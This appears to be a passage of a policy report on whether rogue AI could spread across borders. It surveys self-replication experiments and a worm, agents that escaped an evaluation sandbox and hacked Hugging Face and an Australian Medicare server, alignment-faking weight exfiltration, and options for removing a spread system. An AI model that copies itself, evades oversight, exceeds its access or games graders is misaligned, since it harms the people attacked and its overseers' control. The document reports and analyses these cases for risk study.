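Palisade also tested whether a model could copy itself from one country to another. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The copy in India was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

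The researchers had made the task easy, though. They rented all four machines, equipped each with a suitable chip, gave each target one simple weakness and no defences, and told the agent where to find the next one. In a separate test, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first target, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one try, all three steps would succeed in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Outside a laboratory, an agent could try again on other machines.

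Like an infection, copies multiply only if each leaves more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. Suppose a copy has a one-in-three chance of copying itself to any suitable server it can reach. If it can reach only two, it leaves an average of two-thirds of a successor, and the population dies out. If it can reach thirty, it leaves an average of ten, and the population grows. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding reachable, badly protected servers with the right chips, because few servers on the internet have such chips. Copies would usually have time to multiply before anyone noticed them, since each took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite.

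*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm from the University of Toronto and Cambridge that avoids part of the hardware problem. It uses an open-weight model that needs only one specialised chip. When the worm takes over a machine with such a chip, it installs the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to that model. Even a networked gadget can therefore help the worm spread, and defenders have no central computer to shut down.

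The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8 per cent, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that had become public only after the model's training ended. A patch protected computers against WannaCry, but Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw would not stop a worm that can look for another.

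The 61.8 per cent figure is not a forecast for a real office, because the researchers had planted common weaknesses on the machines and nobody was defending them. But they also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. Guan and colleagues therefore tested copying thoroughly but barely tested survival. The same is true of the Palisade experiments, in which no defender looked for the copies.

Both teams also told their systems to spread, which would be misuse if a criminal did it. The evidence is mixed on whether a model would copy itself on its own initiative. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training,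 the rate was 0.5 per cent. They also cite Zhang and others, who found that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of computers and put under operational pressure.

An agent can replicate without having survival as a goal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down services that an agent runs. The agent might copy itself only to keep those services available, as the shopkeeper's agent did to keep her website online.

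Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported a calmer view among outside experts, who saw the Palisade work more as a preview of future hacking tools than as a case of AI escaping control. That is a fair reading of what the researchers did. But the tests used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and success rates had been rising steeply, so the results probably understate what the best models can do now.

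The companies have made replication less prominent in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category and no longer uses it to decide whether a model can go on sale.

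### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents got out of an OpenAI test environment and into another company's computers, though no one had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were probably impossible.

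Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents using this improvised message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

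The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected an automated grader to read their records and fail them for getting the answers improperly, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

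On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within another 13 hours they had administrator access in several of its computer clusters. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents ran code on 41 production workers, the units that process users' datasets. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on four outside services, according to Quartz (2026).

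The attack weakened sharply at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, the day after an internal alarm. It had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June, its staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board that agents were using at the time, and decided that the run could continue.

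Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their account is independent, but OpenAI set its scope and could redact it. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too many records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Their findings on the number of agents and the course of the attack are better supported than their account of motives, because they are also based on the message board itself.

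### The Medicare breach

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so the July attack is better evidence that agents can leave their developer's network than that they can reach another country. An earlier incident in Australia provides evidence that they can cross borders.

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. At the Medicare portal, it obtained public and non-public data, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.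 Like the agents in the July attack, it lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the public tip address of the Australian agency that runs Medicare. Agency staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email was sent.

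Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in a speech at the UN the same week Bengio addressed the Security Council. He said nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

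The known harm was small. But the agent had an ordinary research task, and Australia had no part in building it, testing it or deciding which safeguards to remove.

### Where the models were running

In both cases, agents ran code on computers outside OpenAI's control. At Hugging Face, they installed a small script that fetched instructions and sent back results. They also took over a customer's container (a walled-off environment) at the cloud company Modal and used it as a relay. On the Australian server, the agent left a test file.

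None of these was a copy of the model. The model produced its instructions on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes no transfer of weights to anyone else. The script at Hugging Face could not have planned its next move without those instructions. In the Australian case, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had established ongoing access. On the available evidence, OpenAI's agents acted remotely without copying themselves, and they had nothing running abroad for anyone to remove.

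Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's safety tests, describes a model that found and exploited real weaknesses and escaped a sandbox. Air and colleagues note that this 2026 case involved no transfer of weights either.

One argument that borders offer little protection is that these incidents had ordinary causes. An agent looking for statistics got into an Australian government server, though nobody was attacking Australia. Nobody at OpenAI ordered an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own barriers failed first, and distance did not slow the agents down. If an agent can do this by accident, a more capable one trying to escape might do much worse.

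Others will conclude from how the incidents ended that OpenAI could still shut its models down, even though its laboratory was badly secured. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all known workloads on that family of research models and secured their weights, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It could do this because it owned the machines. OpenAI has also reported that the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it tested models with the software and instructions of its public products.

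The second reading is right about where control lay, but shutting the systems down was slower than it sounds. The first wave of agents stopped before OpenAI knew about the attack, and Hugging Face expelled the last of them. On 29 July, nine days after it began shutting things down, OpenAI found one more version of the research model still running on its own premises. In Australia, up to 54 days passed before the company recorded what had happened. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour to install a copy. The Medicare agent had plenty of time to do the same, but it may not have had the opportunity, because a statistics server probably lacks the chips to run a frontier model.

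Shutting down individual agents also did not end their work, because later agents could pick up their notes and keys. On 6 July, after agents had taken over the package store, OpenAI replaced it with a clean one, which erased their messages. Two days later, agents had built another message board. The agent that founded it later passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and the successor assigned work to hundreds of other agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

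The first step of the argument is therefore already partly true. An AI system can reach another country without anyone intending it to, and small open-weight models can copy themselves between countries when the targets are easy. Nobody has shown a frontier model moving its own weights to an outsider's computer, or any model surviving a serious attempt to remove it. But a frontier model wouldn't need to move its own weights if a thief stole them or its developer published them. Whether a model could survive removal depends largely on how hard it is to hide one that needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

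### Many agents and no single origin

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents rather than in one system at one laboratory. Under this "patchwork AGI hypothesis", each agent is less capable than an AGI, but the agents have complementary skills and tools. One might write software, another negotiate contracts and a third manage payments. Together they might do most intellectual work, though none could do so alone.

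If the three agents belonged to companies in Canada, India and Brazil, the group would exist in several countries from the start and would not need to copy itself abroad. Each company could switch off only its own agent, and might find that agent harmless. A regulator who tested the agents one by one could also miss the problem. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards on the interactions between agents, such as controlled markets in which agents have reputations and auditors can trace their actions.

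The Hugging Face attack gives the idea some support. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. But those agents were less varied than a patchwork would be. Nearly all ran on the same model, and all ran at one company, which could stop them together.

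A real patchwork could be more fragile in another way. If the group depended on the Indian company's payment agent, it might stop working when the company withdrew that agent. The group would be hard to stop only if other agents could take over the missing role, as successors did on OpenAI's message board, and if the people controlling those agents also had not noticed or did not want to intervene.

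## Whether other countries could keep it out or withstand it

A government could try to protect its people from a foreign rogue system by keeping it off the country's computers or by limiting the harm once it got in. Step 2 of the argument predicts that neither would work.

The first argument for this prediction is that countries share so much. A hospital in Norway and one in Peru may run their websites on the same software, protect patients' records with the same encryption and buy antibiotics that depend on the same factory's ingredients. Their patients also share an atmosphere. Someone who finds a flaw in the software can attack both hospitals, however careful either government has been.

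A system more capable than its opponents could also look for the weakest defence. Suppose a country has 1,000 water companies, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping a particular attacker out. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one. If the companies all run the same software, the chances are not independent, so the attacker will more often fail completely, but when it succeeds it may get into hundreds.

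### Two flaws that every country shared

In August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over, without a password, almost any server that runs PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team at Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently a few weeks later. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. The faulty code was over ten years old. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but PHP's maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them at the time.

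The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Pearlman (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that a small group kept the secret for about ten weeks so that the biggest web hosts could install the fix before its public release on 21 October. The day before the release, details leaked onto forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. The EU's and Britain's cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

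Some attackers knew about the PHP2Shell flaws before patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October. Whittaker thinks these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

The mass break-ins many people expected did not happen. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers. OffSeq, a site that tracks security threats, has since listed real victims, including devices made by Palo Alto Networks, and puts the number of unpatched servers in the millions. Whittaker attributes the mild outcome to the secrecy and to the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit.

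The PHP case is good evidence that countries are exposed together, since a single flaw put websites everywhere at risk, but it is much weaker evidence that they could not withstand an attack. The patch also worked in every country, and anyone who could go offline for a few days was safe without it. But those defenses depended on the flaws being found first by people who wanted to fix them, and a rogue system would have had no reason to report them.

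The second event concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

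These weaknesses will take longer to repair than the flaws in PHP, which a patch to one program can correct. A weakness in the mathematics means replacing the method in every program and device that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A provincial hospital with two technicians will probably need longer. The switch also protects only new messages. If a spy agency recorded a ministry's encrypted emails in 2020 and later learns to break that encryption, it can read them even if the ministry has since switched.

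Other governments also had to rely on what the companies and Washington chose to tell them. On 2 December, three American agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) pointed out. The companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). That secrecy will probably not delay others for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could as well, and the joint statement includes the warning that "American labs are not the only research labs."

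But any country can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. In both cases a defence existed or people could build one, and the danger came in the months before everyone had it.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the best-known argument that societies can cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world because organisations were slow to change how they worked. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A model may be able to run a power station, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it, and people can decide how much control to give it and which safeguards to keep.

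Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose policies that try to keep advanced AI in a few trusted hands. Such a policy fails as soon as one capable model gets out, and it leaves society with little practice at defending itself. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to absorb and limit harm from any source. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email filter, a bank's fraud checks or a suspicious accountant can still stop the fraud later, and these defenses work equally well whichever country the model came from.

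If most harm from AI is like this, step 2 is false. A country could defend its own banks, power stations and hospitals without a foreign laboratory's cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reach a related conclusion in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a study for RAND. They want the United States to put resilience and avoiding disaster ahead of both winning the race to AGI and slowing it down.

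Physical limits support the resilience argument. An intelligent system can design a weapon in an afternoon, but somebody must still buy the materials, build the equipment and run the tests. Bacteria need time to grow, however capable the experimenter is. Each step takes time and gives suppliers, customs officers or neighbours a chance to notice the project.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people at the tasks that matter most for power. They predict that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The cryptography findings count against assuming that this holds for all tasks, because AI found mathematical weaknesses that specialists had missed. But most ways of killing people, unlike mathematical proofs, require access to the physical world.

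Defenders can also use AI, and developers can give it to them first. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

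The head start lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, offers defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*. Patch the Planet, part of Daybreak, funded Calif's audit of PHP. By June it had also found five exploitable flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser and ten in Apple's Safari, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

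How much early access protects other countries depends on what the chosen organisations fix. A fix to Chrome reaches users in Kenya within days, even if no Kenyan organisation is in the programme. A fix to an American bank's in-house software protects only that bank, so a Kenyan bank with similar mistakes in its own code stays exposed. Early access also depends on the developer knowing what its model can do and choosing to wait, and the developer in step 3 who builds a rogue system by accident may do neither.

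### The balance between attack and defence

The balance between attack and defence is the cost of causing a given harm compared with the cost of preventing it. AI can lower both costs. If it cuts the cost of an attack by 90% but only halves the cost of the matching defence, the defender is worse off despite having better tools. Nobody has measured the balance for AI as a whole, and a single figure would mean little because different kinds of attack work differently.

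In computer security, the defender has to close every way in because an attacker needs only one. A patch can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was. The Hacker News describes attackers using AI to shorten the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it. But defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and once one person has written a patch, copying it takes almost no effort. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated bug-finding to favour defenders for this reason.

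Fixing software flaws now seems harder than finding them. OpenAI describes defenders as overwhelmed by the number of flaws that AI finds. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a program in which engineers check each finding before it reaches the volunteers and small teams who maintain shared software, then help write the repair. In the long run, well-maintained software may become very hard to attack. Until then, attackers can use old flaws faster than people can repair them, and some factory controllers and hospital scanners may never receive a patch.

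Biology is less favourable to defenders. Billions of people cannot be immunised overnight, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took nearly a year to develop. Bengio argues that an attacker could develop a pathogen in secret and release it at once, while defenders struggled to find a cure. He adds that armies have mostly avoided biological weapons for fear of infecting their own side, but that this risk would not deter a rogue AI. Some defences, including masks, air filters and closed borders, work even against an unidentified pathogen, but a country must prepare them in advance.

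The physical limits matter most here, because someone has to make the pathogen. Many experts are reassured that this takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and rarely write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case makes the barrier less reassuring, because it shows that a determined person can do difficult chemistry. Some reassurance remains, though, because growing and spreading a virus takes other skills.

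No patch or vaccine protects people against persuasion. Bengio cites an experiment at the Swiss university EPFL in which GPT-4, given personal information about the people it was talking to, persuaded them better than ordinary humans did. Changing a stranger's opinion in a debate is much easier than talking an engineer into opening a dam, but a rogue system could approach a million people and need only ten to agree. Institutions can defend themselves by limiting what any one person can do, as a bank does when it requires two signatures for a large transfer.

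How far the harm from a successful attack spreads matters as much as how easily the attack succeeds. A break-in at the worst-defended water company harms one town, but a contagious virus from the worst-defended laboratory can reach every country. The argument from the weakest defence therefore supports step 2 for contagious diseases and for software that very many organisations share. For most other targets, it gives reason to expect serious local harm.

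### Nine careful developers and one careless one

Pointers Gone Wild's *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* is an essay by a programmer who once worked at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It describes a hypothetical in which nine laboratories build safe AGI and a tenth builds one with dangerous aims. Optimists hope the nine safe systems would protect everyone from the dangerous one.

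If all ten systems have the same amount of computing power, the nine defenders together have nine times as much as the attacker. They can stop an attack as long as stopping it takes less than nine times the resources needed to launch it. Suppose the rogue system spreads through a flaw in a common operating system. One careful system finds the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to every computer in the world, so the defence takes little effort and the nine win. But if the rogue system persuades someone to release a virus in an airport, the defenders may have to vaccinate billions of people against a virus made in one laboratory. Nine times the computing power might let them design the vaccine in a day, but they would still have to produce and deliver the doses.

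The nine also have to know they are under attack. The essay raises the concern that people surrounded by safe systems would assume somebody had solved safety, and that a deceptive system could carry out a plan over years. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need for any international response. A government that blames a rival state for a rogue system's attack may retaliate against the country whose help it needs.

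Even after the nine systems have identified the dangerous one, they need permission to act. A Canadian company's AI cannot lawfully enter a Brazilian hospital's network to remove an intruder unless the hospital lets it in. Removal is harder still if a state is protecting the dangerous system. In the essay's scenario, Russia, frightened by American and Chinese progress, hurriedly builds a system called Guardian and hands it more and more of the government. By the time anyone abroad understands that Guardian is in charge, it controls nuclear weapons. The nine systems might defend other countries' computers very well and still be unable to remove it.

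Finally, if all ten laboratories train their models in similar ways, some of the other nine may have the same fault that made the tenth dangerous. Bengio makes a similar point when he rejects the idea that good people's AIs would outnumber bad people's, because an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI shares them.

### Removing a system that has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures that might be used against a rogue system already running in many countries. He chose measures that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. For each one, he worked out what would have to be true for it to succeed.

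The most violent measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulse might not destroy the intended machines, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field about tenfold and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack.

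Shutting down the internet may be impossible, though it looks like a gentler option. One method is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct data, but most of those operators are probably outside the United States. Another is to target the 13 root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book. American organisations run most of them, and the other operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But computers keep copies of the address book, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses instead. Physically cutting connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, many of them still in planning. Any of these methods would at best contain the rogue system, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

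Vermeer mentions in passing that withdrawing internet routes might cut the United States off from the rest of the world. That would be like New Zealand closing its borders against COVID-19. It could help a country that acted before the system arrived, but it would do nothing about copies already inside, and the cost to the country's economy would be enormous.

The third measure is to fight the rogue system with specialised AI. One type would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. It could run on entire data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power from one badly defended machine after another. This gives the optimists in the case of the nine developers a reason for hope. But Vermeer warns that restrictions strong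 enough to keep the hunter/killer AI under control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue system. He considers AI tools more promising than the other two measures, though still highly speculative.

He concludes that existing tools probably would not work reliably, so prevention and advance planning with other countries matter more. This conclusion applies to a very bad situation, in which a system has spread or will soon spread worldwide, threatens catastrophe and might survive without human maintenance. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or bargain with the system. If many governments prepared local measures in advance, they might together achieve what one government could not. His study therefore suggests that the strongest country could not reliably rescue the others alone, but it provides little evidence about an early,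 coordinated response.

### Worldwide harm and the end of humanity

A rogue system that nobody could remove might still leave many people alive. Vermeer led an earlier RAND study, published in May 2025, on whether AI could cause human extinction, and he described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

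Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and cold. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team considered disease a plausible route to human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 per cent lethality. The AI system would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

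Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that an AI system would need to do four things to succeed: adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep operating after society collapsed. They thought someone could plausibly create such a system, perhaps without meaning to, but that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

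This careful argument is about what would be physically possible, and it gives no probability. It also covers only three kinds of threat, all of which people already understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence might use technology that no human team would think of. They also think it could cause extinction without intending to, since people could die as a side effect of its other aims.

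The study also uses a much stricter standard for failure than step 2 requires. Vermeer's team did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as meeting it. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as devastating civilisation, and a pathogen that left 800,000 survivors would far exceed that threshold. Someone can accept everything in the RAND study and still think that a rogue system could ruin every country. The study does weaken arguments that treat any loss of control as the end of humanity. An attack that killed a million people in twelve countries would be a worldwide disaster, but governments could recover, learn from it and prepare for the next attempt.

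*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences that could reliably stop even a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect people from a terrorist, a hostile state or a company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Even open-weight models would no longer threaten humanity's survival. But such defences would be difficult to build, and the attempt might fail.

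### Whether small failures would come first

Countries need time to build resilience. After the WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted hospitals, more of them installed security patches. Governments can learn from AI failures in the same way if those failures start small and grow gradually, but not if the first serious failure is also the worst.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual course because, they argue, an AI system will have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone lets it run something important. If a system badly misunderstood its instructions, the problem would show up in those earlier tasks, where it could do little harm. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach fit this pattern, since agents did alarming things but caused limited damage.

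In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects an AI system clever enough to plan to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and to act on its real aims once nobody can stop it. He calls this a "treacherous turn". Unlike an impulsive or clumsy system, a patient one would not produce small failures, so a long period without them could mean either that AI had become safe or that it had become better at hiding its aims.

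Experiments can help tell these apart. A developer can deliberately plant a harmful habit in a model and see whether a separate team finds it. It can also compare how a model behaves when its situation suggests that someone is watching and when it suggests that nobody is. A quiet period would be reassuring if auditors nearly always caught planted faults, but not if models that passed every test regularly turned out later to have hidden something. The record of 2026 is mixed. Small failures came first, but Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

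People also have to act on the warnings they get. Irei asked in December whether the PHP alarm had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Any well-handled warning invites that question, because a good response prevents the damage that would have proved the danger was real. What changes afterwards is a better sign of learning. The foundation that maintains PHP told Reuters that it was receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors, according to Whittaker. If the time from finding a flaw to patching most servers falls over the next few years, societies are adapting. In October the repair took ten weeks, and some attackers were still four days ahead of it.

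## How each country's safety depends on the others

Step 3 of the argument is the prediction that people could build a dangerous system in more places than any one state controls. This is already literally true if anyone can build such a system at all, because the United States and China both train powerful models and neither controls the other's laboratories. But the number of places still matters, because an arrangement covering two hundred laboratories in fifty countries would have to be very different from one that two governments could agree on between themselves.

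### How many places could build one

An organisation that wants a powerful model can train one, or it can download an open-weight model that somebody else has trained.

Almost anyone can download an open-weight model, and the available ones are not far behind the best models. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) had matched its score. By this measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship releases since 2024 were between two and six months behind on the day they came out, so the gap is not obviously closing.

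The gap between open and closed models is wider on some tests. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train models, deliberately or not, on public questions. Companies may also reach a given score with private models before the public sees it, as Raschka points out, so a leading laboratory's lead over a hobbyist is probably longer than any of these figures.

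A lag of half a year gives little protection if last spring's models were already dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions without human help. Each attack cost about $1,000. The same approach did not work on Chrome.

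Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, as *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out. AISI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Other countries can use those months to prepare, but they get them only once for each level of ability.

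Using a model also keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, computing that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in one year and less than $6,000 in two. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

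But this is the price of running a model. The cost of training one falls more slowly. The estimate that Ho and colleagues cite works out to about a threefold drop each year.

A few countries also dominate training. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for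 packaging.

These shares are only partly reassuring, because the total is growing so quickly. Emberson estimates, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, a country that kept a tenth of the total would have more in two years than the whole world has now. Its laboratories might never lead, but they would reach any given level of danger a couple of years after the leaders did. Some chips also get past export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that this gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

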